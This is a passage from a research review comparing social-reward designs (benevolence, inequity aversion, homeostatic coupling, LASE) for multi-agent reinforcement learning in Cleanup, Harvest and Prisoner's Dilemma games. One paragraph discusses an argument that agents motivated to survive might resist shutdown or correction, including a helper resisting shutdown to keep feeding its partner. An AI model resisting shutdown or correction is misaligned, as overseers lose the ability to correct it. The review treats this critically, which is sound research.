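### Who cleans in Cleanup

The main Cleanup results, for groups of five that could see the whole map, were:

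| Agents | Collective return | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 248 ± 198 | 5 | 37 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 | 70 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 1,405 ± 316 | 5 | 65 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 ± 107 | 96 | 178 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the reward | 1,512 ± 140 | 0 | 85 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 ± 141 | 83 | 214 |
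| Inequity aversion, estimates in the policy update | 590 ± 188 | 40 | 102 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward with look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 | 270 |

Benevolent agents with true rewards split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. A benevolent agent values an apple the same whichever of the others eats it, so the motive doesn't discourage this division.

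In the last row, by contrast, inequity-averse agents using estimates and the look-ahead each ate about a fifth of the apples. The two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, not far from the 40% they would do under an equal split. The group collected about 12% fewer apples than the benevolent group, but the intervals overlap, so that difference is uncertain. Its Nash welfare was 270, compared with 70 for the benevolent group, a difference much larger than the uncertainty.

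Inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards, even though the estimates contain less information. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that cleans look too far behind the others. With a strong guilt penalty, agents that saw true rewards stopped eating, so the tuning rule resulted in a weak penalty.

The look-ahead probably explains much of the difference. It roughly doubled the return of the agents using estimates, so without it they would have collected fewer apples than the agents with true rewards. The main Cleanup results do not include inequity-averse agents with both true rewards and the look-ahead.

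The ranking also changed with group size. With three agents, inequity aversion produced 820 apples with true rewards and 664 ± 213 with estimates and the look-ahead. With seven agents, it produced 345 ± 296 with true rewards and 1,006 ± 133 with estimates and the look-ahead. Seven agents using estimates did about as well without the look-ahead, so the look-ahead can't fully explain why they outperformed agents using true rewards.

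### Fines and monopolies in Harvest

In Harvest, groups of seven produced these results:

| Agents | Collective return | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 211 ± 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 657 ± 86 | 1 | 6 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 744 ± 128 | 3 | 27 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | −1,935 ± 4,576 | −771 | 0.2 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the policy update | 416 ± 86 | 9 | 36 |
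| Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward with look-ahead | 271 ± 66 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Control with no social information | 302 ± 64 | 31 | 42 |

Benevolence and social value orientation with true rewards had the highest totals, but in the benevolent groups one agent took most of the apples. Benevolent agents using estimates in the policy update collected less but divided it more evenly. They ate their apples at step 195 on average, compared with step 46 for independent learners. When an agent takes all the apples from a patch, its critic lowers its predictions for nearby agents, which makes the agent less likely to do it again.

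Estimating rewards was hardest in this game. The reward model relied on image features that the agent had learned for choosing actions, and the fine of 50 points dominated its training. The gap between true and estimated rewards may therefore be due more to this particular model than to estimating rewards in general.

The return of −1,935 for inequity aversion is an average of very different runs. Its interval is about as wide as if seven groups had earned almost nothing and one had lost about 15,500 points. Since each hit with the fining beam reduces the group's return by 51 points, that loss would take about 300 hits in one episode. The Nash welfare of 0.2 suggests that harvesting had nearly stopped in most groups, so the motive failed generally even if the large loss came from a single group.

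Envy explains both the fines and the variation between runs. In the earlier example with an envy weight of 5, a fine lowered the leader's running sum from 10 to −40. The leader is then far behind everyone, and if it is also envious, it loses about 209 points at that step. Fining one of the others in return would reduce the loss to about 160. A single fine can therefore set off retaliation, while a group that avoids the first fine may continue without any. Agents using estimates had a weaker envy penalty and kept harvesting.

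The control in the last row adds an agent's own running sum to its reward and uses no information about other agents. It had the highest Nash welfare of any design in Harvest, so a high welfare score in that game is not evidence of concern for others. The control also collected more than ordinary independent learners, and its interval overlaps with that of benevolent agents using estimates. The evidence that the benevolent agents' social motive raised the total is therefore weaker than a comparison with 211 would suggest.

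These rankings may not hold for larger groups. Mohamed and colleagues found that, with nine agents, benevolence and inequity aversion ended with large negative returns whether they used true rewards or estimates. Social value orientation also ended with a large negative return, −1,720, when it used true rewards.

### When agents see only part of the map

In a further test, each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window around itself. Mohamed and colleagues retuned the agents on two seeds and trained them for longer. In Cleanup, benevolent agents that used estimated rewards in the policy update still collected about 1,280 apples without memory and 1,725 with it. Those that used true rewards collected more, about 1,900 without memory and 2,196 with it, but the poorest agent again got nothing.

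Inequity aversion with the look-ahead, the fairest design under the full view, now failed. The failure came from the critic, which had to estimate another agent's position from a window onto a different part of the map. An error in that estimate can make an agent seem far ahead when it isn't, and the guilt penalty then discourages that agent from eating. The reward estimates remained accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards.

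Two further tests without memory support this explanation. Removing the look-ahead raised the return from 0 to 111 apples. Adding it to inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards lowered their return from 573 to 0. But 111 is far below 573, so the look-ahead may not have been the only problem.

### When agents value apples differently

Self-referenced estimates are wrong when agents get different rewards for the same event. In a Cleanup test, two of the five agents earned 2 points per apple and the other three earned 1, so each agent misjudged the rewards of agents in the other group. The researchers kept the settings they had chosen for equal rewards.

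The estimates still led to more equal returns. Under benevolence, the poorest agent earned 101 with estimated rewards and 1 with true rewards. Under inequity aversion, it earned 224 and 117, respectively. In every design, the agents with the more valuable apples ate about as many apples as the others, so they earned about twice as much.

The test doesn't show whether misjudging others is harmful, because even agents that could see the true values did not adjust for them. A stronger guilt penalty might have made them adjust. In the unequal Harvest game used by Demir and colleagues, envy made the low earners stop moving, which suggests that seeing the difference can sometimes be worse. An agent using self-referenced estimates would count everyone's apples at its own value. This might prevent the response, but nobody has tested it in that game.

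### Findings that recur across studies

Independent learners do badly in both Cleanup and Harvest under several algorithms. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, trained five PPO agents without social rewards, and every agent's reward declined during training in both games. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, the apples ran out with ten agents using deep Q-learning. Independent learners' results vary widely, though, from no apples in some versions of Cleanup to 248 in this one.

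Several studies found that the best motive depends on the game. Guilt helped in Cleanup both in the original inequity-aversion experiments and here. In Harvest, concern for total reward seems more useful than concern for equality. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* found that altruism contributed most in that game. An extreme preference for fairness somewhat improved a five-agent group's results but did not fully prevent them from declining.

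The most consistent finding is that groups can earn a high total reward while sharing the burden unequally. This happened with pairs trained on the group's reward in Cleanup, prosocial agents in the influence experiments and pure altruists in HarvestPatch. These studies used different algorithms and group sizes, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one set-up.

### Why results for envy in Harvest conflict

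The studies disagree most about inequity aversion in Harvest:

| Experiment | Agents | Algorithm | Effect of a hit | Result compared with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | A3C | Fine of 50 | Higher return |
| *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* | 2 | A2C | Fine of 50 | Slightly lower return, with one seed |
| Demir and colleagues, beams of unequal width | 10 | Deep Q-learning | Removal for 25 steps | Higher return |
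| Demir and colleagues, unequal rewards | 10 | Deep Q-learning | Removal for 25 steps | Low earners stopped moving |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Fine of 50 | Far lower return |

The type of punishment may partly explain the conflicting results. Removing an agent protects apples and takes no points from anyone, while a fine lowers the group's total and can provoke another fine. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the original experiments also used fines and still found an improvement.

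Weights are another likely cause, since a setting that works well in one game can be useless in another. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, used an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05, the values that had worked best in the original experiments. One of their games was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1, while a defector who exploits a cooperator gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. By the one-round formula, the defector's guilt penalty is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so defecting against a cooperator yields −0.15, compared with −1 for cooperating. The guilt weight would have to exceed 1/3 to make cooperating the better choice. Their agents did not learn to cooperate.

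Group size, map, algorithm, punishment and weights all changed together, so researchers can't separate their effects using the existing results. Training time may matter too. Agents in the newest comparison trained for 5 million steps in the full-view grid games, while the influence reward in earlier experiments took at least 20 million steps to reach full strength. To find the cause, researchers would have to start from a version where envy works and change one feature at a time.

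### The missing test of homeostatic coupling

No published experiment appears to have tested homeostatic coupling in Escape Room, Cleanup or Harvest. Yoshida and Man mention sequential social dilemmas only as future work. They propose combining coupling with a form of influence reward, so that agents that regulate themselves well could gain influence and improve the well-being of others. Mohamed and colleagues cite the coupling experiments but do not include coupling in their comparison.

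We therefore don't know whether coupling would produce more cooperation than benevolence, guilt or influence rewards. The existing coupling results measure how long two agents survive, which can't be converted into apples collected by a group of five. They also don't show how a coupled group would divide unpleasant work. Coupled agents might take turns cleaning the river as they became hungry, or they might keep one agent cleaning and barely fed while the rest ate.

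Homeostatic agents stop benefiting from food once they are full, so in Harvest they might leave apples unpicked without any concern for others. If a coupled group preserved the orchard, researchers would have to compare it with uncoupled agents that had the same energy needs before attributing this to the coupling.

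## What coupling adds to a weight on another's reward

Homeostatic coupling adds a partner's drive to an agent's own, while a prosocial weight adds a partner's reward. If the partner's reward is homeostatic, the two designs are the same. Any difference in behaviour between them therefore comes from how reward is defined.

### Two ways to write one reward

In the experiments by Yoshida and Man, an agent's reward is $k$ times the fall in the coupled drive. Separating the two bodies gives

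$$\begin{aligned} r &= k\left[(D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}})_{\text{now}} - (D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}})_{\text{next}}\right] \\ &= k\,(D_{\text{self, now}} - D_{\text{self, next}}) + w\,k\,(D_{\text{partner, now}} - D_{\text{partner, next}}) \\ &= r_{\text{self}} + w\,r_{\text{partner}}. \end{aligned}$$

Here $r_{\text{self}}$ is the reward the agent would earn from its own body alone, and $r_{\text{partner}}$ is the reward the partner would earn from its own body with the same scale constant. This is the formula for a prosocial weight, with $b = w$. Yoshida and Man (2024) also describe coupling as a term "in the individual's reward function".

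The equivalence holds over a long run too. Putting the coupled drive into the earlier sum of discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t r_t = k\left[D_{\text{self},0} + w\,D_{\text{partner},0} - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\left(D_{\text{self},t} + w\,D_{\text{partner},t}\right)\right].$$

The agent cannot change the starting drives, and $1-\gamma$ is positive. Maximising the discounted reward therefore means minimising a single quantity, the discounted sum of the agent's own drive plus $w$ times its partner's.

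Keramati and Gutkin proved the single-body version for paths that end at the set point. The infinite sum requires only that drives stay bounded, so it also covers a partner that never recovers. Discounting matters for the partner as well, because without it an agent would lose nothing by letting its partner nearly starve, as long as the partner ended at the same energy level.

The equivalence depends on calculating the two drives separately and then adding them. A designer could instead treat the partner's energy as a second internal quantity in a single drive. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a large deficit in one quantity can then reduce the reward for correcting another, as when hunger makes an animal less interested in sex.

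For example, suppose the drive is a straight-line distance and the partner's squared deficit has a weight of one half. Raising the partner's energy from −0.5 to −0.4 gives the agent a reward of about 0.071 if the agent is at its set point, but only 0.038 if the agent is also at −0.5. A fixed weight on the partner's reward can't reproduce this difference because it doesn't depend on the agent's own hunger. With the squared drives that Yoshida and Man used in the grid and the 2-D field, coupling is exactly equivalent to a fixed weight.

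### How hunger changes the value of a meal

Homeostatic rewards depend on how hungry each agent is. The following example uses the grid experiment's squared drive, set point of 0, meals worth 0.1 and coupling weight of 0.5, with $k$ set to 1 for simplicity. An agent at −0.2 holds one meal.

If an agent at −0.2 eats a meal, its drive falls from 0.04 to 0.01, for a reward of 0.03. If its partner is at −0.5, passing the meal instead lowers the partner's drive from 0.25 to 0.16. With a weight of one half on the partner's reward, the agent earns 0.045 for passing, so it does better to pass. If the partner is also at −0.2, passing earns only 0.015, and the agent does better to eat.

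In general, a meal lowers the drive of an agent with a deficit of $x$ by

$$x^2 - (x-0.1)^2 = 0.2x - 0.01.$$

If the partner's deficit is $y$, passing beats eating when

$$0.5\,(0.2y - 0.01) > 0.2x - 0.01, \quad \text{that is, when } y > 2x - 0.05.$$

An agent at −0.2 therefore passes the meal only if its partner is below −0.35. An agent at −0.53 would need a partner below −1.01, but episodes end at −1, so it never passes. If both deficits are below 0.05, the agent does best to keep the meal, since the meal would take either body further above its set point than it is now below. The rule covers only the next step, whereas a trained agent also accounts for later meals and the time needed to deliver them.

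A fixed coupling weight thus behaves like a changing weight on food. In the first case, feeding the partner was worth 1.5 times as much to the agent as eating, and in the second it was worth half as much. The agent would keep feeding a partner that stayed hungry.

This effect occurs because the drive is squared. If the drive were just the size of the deficit, a meal would be worth 0.1 to anyone with a deficit of at least 0.1, however hungry they were. With a weight of 0.5, the agent would give food to such a partner only when its own deficit was below 0.075. Sanyal's controller starts from an unsquared deficit, which may be one reason its coupling weight had to exceed 0.91 before the agent passed its food.

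The curve also favours dividing food among partners. If an agent has two meals for two partners at −0.3, giving one to each lowers their combined drive by 0.10, while giving both to the same partner lowers it by 0.08. A weighted sum of apples would be the same in both cases. Coupling could therefore provide some of the preference for equality that other designs add as a separate term, but the published experiments gave each agent only one partner, so they did not test this.

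### The same choice under the other motives

Now suppose that the agents earn points instead, with a meal worth 1 to whoever eats it. The agent is still at −0.2.

With a prosocial weight of 0.5, eating earns 1 and passing the food earns 0.5, so the agent never passes it. With a weight above 1, the agent always passes it, even to a partner that is full. A fixed weight on meals cannot make the agent feed a very hungry partner but not a slightly hungry one.

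A guilty agent compares how much each of them has eaten. If it is ahead by at least one meal, eating earns 1 but adds $\beta$ to its guilt penalty, while passing removes $\beta$. It passes if

$$\beta > 1 - \beta, \quad \text{that is, if } \beta > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

An inequity-averse agent that is level with the others or behind them will eat a meal rather than give it away at any guilt weight below 1, the limit that Fehr and Schmidt set. In a group of $N$ agents, one that is ahead of all the others gives the meal away only if its guilt weight is above $(N-1)/N$, or 4/5 in a group of five, because giving narrows its lead over only one of them.

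The guilt weight of 0.05 that worked best for Hughes and colleagues is much too low for a single choice like this, but it has a larger effect in their games, where the penalty recurs at every step.

Guilt also doesn't depend on hunger. In the 2-D field, an accident can drop a well-fed agent to −0.7 and leave it unable to move. If that agent has eaten more meals than its partner so far, the partner has no guilt to relieve by helping.

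An agent with an influence reward gains nothing by feeding a partner that has no actions, so it eats the food instead. In the 2-D field, feeding an immobile partner might earn the agent an influence reward, because the partner could then start to move.

The sympathy method infers another agent's rewards from its behaviour, so it cannot infer the rewards of a partner that cannot act. If the partner could act and the method correctly valued the partner's meals at 1, the agent would do better to pass whenever the partner had the lower expected return after either choice. Because the comparison is between expected returns, hunger itself would not count.

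| Motive | Partner at −0.5 | Partner at −0.2 | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling with $w = 0.5$ | Pass | Eat | Both agents' hunger |
| Weight of 0.5 on the partner's homeostatic reward, added to the agent's own | Pass | Eat | Both agents' hunger |
| Weight of 0.5 on the partner's meals | Eat | Eat | The weight alone |
| Guilt weight between 1/2 and 1 | Pass if ahead | Pass if ahead | Meals eaten so far |
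| Influence, if the partner cannot act | Eat | Eat | Effect on the partner's actions |
| Sympathy, if the partner can act | Pass if the partner has worse prospects | Pass if the partner has worse prospects | Expected returns |

The first two rows match because they describe the same agent. Coupling makes help depend on need because both rewards are homeostatic. A designer could get the same behaviour by putting an ordinary prosocial weight on homeostatic rewards. It is unknown whether this would help in Cleanup or Harvest.

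### Is coupling a relabelled bonus?

Sanyal argues that coupling is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus". A planner with such a bonus would maximise

$$J_{\text{self}} + \beta\,U_{\text{partner}},$$

where $J_{\text{self}}$ scores the agent's own predicted state, $U_{\text{partner}}$ is the partner's welfare and $\beta$ is its weight. Sanyal's planner maximises only $J_{\text{self}}$, and the partner's need enters earlier, through the coupled need.

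For Yoshida and Man's agents, the formula settles the matter: their coupling is a weighted bonus for the partner's homeostatic reward. In Sanyal's controller, one internal signal also works this way. The body-budget error is the coupled need itself, so the score contains

$$-0.4\,(d_{\text{self}} + w\,d_{\text{partner}}),$$

where $d$ is an agent's need. The second part penalises the partner's need directly, just as a welfare bonus would.

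However, this signal accounts for little of the effect. In the single-choice test, raising the coupling weight from 0 to 0.95 increased the score for passing relative to eating by 0.477. Valence contributed 0.400 of this, arousal 0.058 and body-budget error 0.019.

Valence and arousal depend on the partner less directly. The coupled need lowers the controller's prediction of the agent's energy, and the resulting prediction error changes later estimates of it. A partner's hunger can therefore alter how the agent perceives its own body, which a separate bonus would not do. To that extent, Sanyal is right that the two mechanisms differ.

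Sanyal also points to the lesions, which stopped the agent from helping but left the rest of the planner intact. They show that the coupling caused the help. But deleting the bonus from a planner that had one could also stop it from helping, so this result doesn't distinguish coupling from a bonus. A better test, which Sanyal did not run, would match the choices of a coupled planner and a bonus planner in one situation, then look for other situations where their choices differ.

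Coupling can also work when a partner shows signs of hunger but doesn't report its rewards. An agent with a prosocial weight would need to know those rewards.

### Is the result built in?

Agents that could observe a partner's energy but had no coupling did not learn to help. One objection is that the design guaranteed this result, since these agents had little or nothing to gain by helping.

Yoshida and Man make much the same point about the food-sharing game before they describe any training, yet they present the need for an extra motive as their finding. They conclude that the minimal requirement for helping is "an internalized motivation for the well-being of others". That conclusion follows when partners can never return a favour, but it is too general when they can, because a selfish agent might then help for its own benefit.

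Sanyal concedes more, describing observation without coupling as a control condition and leaving open whether observation could support helping in richer systems.

The 2025 paper by Christov-Moore and colleagues describes an agent that shares its world with a pet and seeks the greatest variety of future actions and states instead of a reward. When the agent's representation of the world included the pet's states, it gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move around more. Because of its objective, representing the pet's states also made the agent value variety in them, even though the objective had no term for the pet's welfare. This distinguishes this agent from the uncoupled agents above.

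The objection is weaker against the results for coupled agents. Coupling can make helping worthwhile, but an agent still has to learn to fetch food, carry it and hand it over. Coupling also did not produce a rescue at Sanyal's higher metabolic loads. Comparisons between different coupled agents, such as those with trained and untrained decoders, are more informative.

### The argument from vulnerable bodies

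Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that protecting people requires AI that is fully empathic and has a vulnerable body of its own. Most work on artificial empathy, they say, teaches machines to recognise or imitate emotions without being affected by them, which in their view promotes sociopathic behaviour. Kingson Man is an author of both this paper and the coupling experiments.

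Another of its authors, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, is reported in Crable's university magazine article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* as saying that an empathic AI must act as if harm and benefit to others were happening to itself. The article compares current systems to human sociopaths, who can learn suitable responses to other people's emotions without feeling concern.

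Crable also describes a proposal to give an AI internal variables that stand for its "health", whose balance bad actions would upset and good actions would restore. The designer has to decide which actions are good, so the variables work much like an ordinary reward for approved behaviour. With coupling, the agent's balance depends instead on the partner's condition, whichever action changed it.

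The coupling experiments support one part of the argument, that agents in small simulated worlds can learn to help when a partner's harm counts as their own. The uncoupled agents were indifferent to their partners, but the experiments provide little evidence about sociopathic behaviour because none of the worlds rewarded harm.

The experiments also don't show that the helper has to be vulnerable. Every agent had a body with needs, so there was no comparison with a helper that had none. By the calculation above, a helper whose reward depended only on its partner's drive would hand over a meal whenever the partner's deficit exceeded 0.05. It would help more readily than a vulnerable agent, whose own hunger competes with its partner's.

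Yoshida and Man also define a vulnerable agent as one that not only has needs but finds it harder to look after itself as its condition gets worse. Only agents in the 2-D field clearly meet this definition, because low energy leaves them unable to move. In the other two worlds, a hungry agent can act as well as a full one until the episode ends.

A body may still help an agent learn what hunger looks like. Without energy levels of its own, the agent would have had no examples for training the self-decoder and would have needed another way to learn this.

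In 2025, Christov-Moore and colleagues revised the argument, proposing that care grows out of the conditions embodied agents share. They argue that because an agent is part of its environment and has imperfect control even over its own body, the boundary of the self is flexible and can come to include other agents that reliably coordinate with it.

They cite the coupling experiments as support, but in those experiments the designers, not the agents, set the coupling weight. Agents without coupling also had bodies that could fail, yet they did not come to care for their partners. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since most of the partners had nothing to offer. The theory may also leave out those most in need of care. A coupled agent feeds a partner that can do nothing, whereas an agent that values others for their reliability might have no reason to.

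The 2025 paper acknowledges that an agent motivated to survive might resist being shut down or corrected. It argues that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share our priorities. No coupling experiment included a shutdown, so these claims remain speculative. The helper without needs would have no bodily motive to survive, but it might still resist shutdown to keep feeding its partner.

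### Comparing needs, and wants that are not needs

Coupling adds one body's drive to another's, so the two must be on comparable scales. If a change of units doubled a partner's energy readings, its squared drive would be four times as large, and a coupling weight of 0.5 would have the effect of a weight of 2.

Bodies can also differ in how much energy they gain from the same food. Suppose the partner is large, and a meal raises its energy by only 0.05. If its energy is at −0.5, eating would lower its drive from 0.25 to 0.2025, which is worth about 0.024 to the agent at a weight of 0.5. An agent at −0.2 would earn 0.03 by eating the meal itself, so it would keep the meal even though its partner was much hungrier.

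Yoshida and Man avoid these problems by giving both agents the same kind of body. For a robot and a person, a designer would have to decide how much battery charge corresponds to how much hunger, and the experiments don't show how to do this. Prosocial weights have a similar problem when agents value the same reward differently.

Coupling also leaves out anything a partner wants but doesn't lack. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory applies only to rewards with a regulatory system behind them, and they leave social rewards and novelty for future work. A partner at its set point has a drive of 0, so a coupled agent gets no reward for keeping it company or showing it something new. The designer could add a set point for company or novelty, but would have to decide how much of each is enough.

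Even food can be rewarding when nobody needs it. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ for tasty food:

$$r = D_{\text{now}} - D_{\text{next}} + T$$

With a squared drive, a bonus of $T$ per meal has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/2K$, where $K$ is the energy in a meal. If the bonus is 0.03 and a meal provides 0.1, the set point effectively rises by 0.15. The partner then finds another meal rewarding until it has a surplus of 0.1. A coupled agent that uses the original drive has no reason to feed the partner once the partner's deficit is down to 0.05.

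In this case, coupling and a prosocial weight are no longer equivalent, because the partner's reward includes more than the fall in its drive. An agent with a prosocial weight can gain by giving its partner whatever the partner finds rewarding, while a coupled agent gains only by keeping its partner's body in balance. Coupling may be better for a partner that tends to overeat, but it doesn't help one that is well fed but lonely.

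## Which motives withstand exploitation

A partner exploits a prosocial agent if it gains from the agent's help or restraint, gives nothing back and leaves the agent worse off than a selfish agent would be in the same position. The partner can free ride on what others produce, for example by eating apples that grow after another agent has cleaned the river. It can also get help by signaling need when it lacks nothing. Or it may learn that help always comes and stop looking after itself, so that its need is real but avoidable.

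*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) measures exploitation with a score called Safety. The score is what an agent earns against a selfish partner minus what a selfish agent earns against the same partner. A score of 0 means the agent loses nothing because of its motive, and a negative score means the partner exploits it. Few experiments on social rewards allow this comparison, because the agents usually trained with others like themselves or met partners that could not act.

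### A defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent's utility for each choice is:

| Motive | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Prosocial weight of 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Guilt weight of 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Guilt and envy weights of 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

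The agent with the prosocial weight prefers to cooperate with a defector because its weighted reward is 2 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. This gives it a Safety score of 0 − 1 = −1 per round. The weight stays the same whatever the defector does, so the agent's losses accumulate without limit as the rounds continue.

An inequity-averse agent defects against a defector even without envy, because guilt applies only when the agent is ahead. It cooperates with a cooperator once its guilt weight exceeds 1/4. But both players choose at the same time, so the agent has to act on what it expects the other to do, and a defector can profit until the agent comes to expect defection.

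Suppose the agent starts as if it had seen nine cooperative moves in ten, and updates that count after each round. With a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy, it cooperates as long as it estimates the chance that its partner will cooperate at above 1/2, so a constant defector exploits it for eight rounds. Adding an envy weight of 0.5 raises the threshold to 3/4, and the defector exploits it for only two rounds. The agent with the prosocial weight would lose a point in each of the first hundred rounds.

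An agent with an influence reward also defects here, because it earns no influence reward from a partner that always defects. Whether an agent with the sympathy function cooperates with a defector depends on the constant that sets how strongly the function responds to the gap between the two agents.

### Free riders in games over time

Guilt protects an agent from exploitation less well in a group than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt raised cooperation in Cleanup only when most of the group had it. An agent in Cleanup cannot limit the benefits of its cleaning to cooperators, since anyone in the field can eat the apples. Suppose a guilty agent has a running sum of 6, two cleaners have 2 each and two free riders have 10 each. The agent has less than the free riders but more than the cleaners, so guilt still leads it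 to clean the river, and the free riders eat some of the apples that grow as a result.

Hughes and colleagues infer exploitability from the failure of mixed groups. That is weaker evidence than a Safety score, which would compare a guilty agent's earnings with a selfish agent's in the same group.

Envy deters over-harvesting in Harvest, but only through fines that waste much of the group's reward. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents that hand out fines will mainly fine defectors, because fining one another would risk retaliation. This need not hold in other groups, since selfish agents may punish cooperators to stop them from succeeding, as Willis and colleagues point out.

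Agents that put a fixed weight on others' rewards also do badly against selfish agents in larger games. Gao and Ventresca linked agents in networks where some cared about their neighbours' rewards and others cared only about their own. In most of their Harvest and Cleanup networks, at least one of the agents with the most links earned the least. The most self-interested agents over-harvested or left the cleaning to others.

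Lerer and Peysakhovich measured vulnerability to exploitation most directly. They trained pairs of agents in the game Coins on the sum of both agents' rewards (a prosocial weight of 1). These agents earned 68 each when they played together, but their Safety score was −58. A new selfish agent that trained against one of them learned to take its coins.

### Coupling and a partner that never forages

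No coupling experiment has paired a helper with a partner that could feed itself but chose not to. The following illustration, which is not an experimental finding, uses the one-step feeding rule to give some idea of what would happen.

With a coupling weight of 0.5 and meals worth 0.1, the helper passes a meal when its partner's deficit is more than about twice its own. A free rider that is already well fed gets nothing, because another meal would not lower its drive. It therefore cannot use the helper to build up a surplus. A prosocial weight on points does not limit exploitation in this way.

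A partner that never forages can exploit the helper, because the rule doesn't depend on why the partner is hungry. Suppose each agent uses 0.003 units of energy per step, as in the grid experiment, and the helper can find one meal every 20 steps. That supplies 0.005 units per step, which is more than enough for one agent but too little for two. If the helper follows the rule, the two agents' combined deficit grows by 0.001 per step. After 900 steps, the helper is at about −0.32 and its partner at about −0.58. The helper is never the hungrier of the two, but it ends up much worse off than a selfish agent, which would stay near its set point.

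A lower weight shifts the shortage to the partner. At a weight of 0.25, the helper would be at −0.21 and the partner at −0.69. But the designer has to choose the weight in advance, and a low weight leaves the partner just as hungry whether it is unable or unwilling to feed itself.

If food is plentiful, the helper stays healthy, but its partner may never learn to forage. In that case the helper passes a meal whenever the partner's deficit exceeds 0.05. At exactly that deficit, a meal moves the partner from 0.05 below its set point to 0.05 above it, so its drive doesn't change and it earns no reward for eating. A partner that gets help this promptly gains almost nothing by finding food itself, so it can become dependent without planning to exploit the helper.

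Among the environments with homeostatic coupling, only Yoshida and Man's 2-D field lets both agents forage. But the two agents share one network, so the partner could not learn to forage less independently of what the helper learned. Testing whether the partner comes to depend on help would require training the agents with separate networks and comparing how often the partner forages with a coupled helper and with a selfish one.

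### Whether the signal of need is true

Coupled help depends on accurate information about the partner's state. Sanyal's lesion with an incorrect value for the partner's energy shows that a wrong signal can withhold help from a partner in need. The feeding rule implies that a wrong signal can also draw help to a partner that needs none, but no coupling experiment has tested this. Under this rule, a helper at −0.2 keeps its meal if it correctly estimates that its partner is also at −0.2, but gives the meal away if it wrongly estimates the partner at −0.4.

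Yoshida and Man's self-decoder cannot detect when its estimate of a partner's state is wrong, because it decodes the partner's expression as if it were the agent's own. This was safe in their experiments because no agent could choose what to display. Successful helping does not show that the estimates were right, since some agents with untrained decoders also kept their partners alive.

A helper could check expressions against what it has seen its partner eat. In the grid, a meal adds 0.1 energy and ten steps use up 0.03, so ten steps after a meal the partner's energy must be 0.07 higher than before the meal. An estimate far below that level is suspect. The check would be less reliable in the 2-D field, where an accident can suddenly drain a partner's energy. It also needs a record of meals, which a helper that sees only part of the world may not have.

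The other motives don't rely on displays. An agent with a prosocial weight on points doesn't respond to need, although a false report of reward could mislead it. The self-referenced estimates of Mohamed and colleagues come from other agents' observations and actions during training. None of these experiments included a partner that tried to mislead the agent.

### LASE: giving according to help received

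An agent can also make its generosity depend on how its partner behaves, as in Kong and colleagues' LASE ("learning to balance altruism and self-interest based on empathy"). At every step, a LASE agent gives each of the others a share of its extrinsic reward and keeps the rest. As in the reward exchange of Willis and colleagues, these gifts leave the total reward unchanged, but each agent decides alone how much to give.

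The share that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$ depends on how much better $j$'s action was for $i$ than $i$ had expected:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(a_j) - \sum_{a'} \hat\pi_j(a')\,Q_i(a')}{(N-1)\left(\max_{a'} Q_i(a') - \min_{a'} Q_i(a')\right)}$$

$Q_i(a')$ is the return that $i$ expects if $j$ takes action $a'$ and everyone else acts as they did. Agent $j$ actually took action $a_j$, and $\hat\pi_j(a')$ is the probability that $i$ had assigned to $a'$. The denominator keeps the share below $1/(N-1)$, so an agent cannot give away more than it has. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing.

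To predict $j$'s action, the agent has to guess what $j$ can see. One network turns the agent's own observation into an imagined observation for $j$, and another predicts what an agent would do given that observation. The second network learns from the agent's own experience, so this method is also self-referenced.

Under this formula, if an agent in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma expects cooperation with probability $q$, it gives a partner that cooperates a share $1-q$ of its reward and a partner that defects nothing. When both cooperate, the agent gives away 1.5 of its 3 points if $q$ is 0.5, and only 0.3 if $q$ is 0.9.

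LASE therefore rewards help that it did not expect, so a partner that always cooperates eventually gets no reward from it. This limits how often LASE agents cooperate. Under the learning rule that Kong and colleagues derive, two LASE agents in this game would end up cooperating 75% of the time, where cooperating and defecting both give an average payoff of 2.5. In a milder version with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, two trained agents cooperated about 93% of the time.

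The formula also implies that LASE protects the agent that uses it but not its partners. Against a partner that always cooperates and gives no gifts, a LASE agent stops giving and earns 4 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating.

### LASE in larger games

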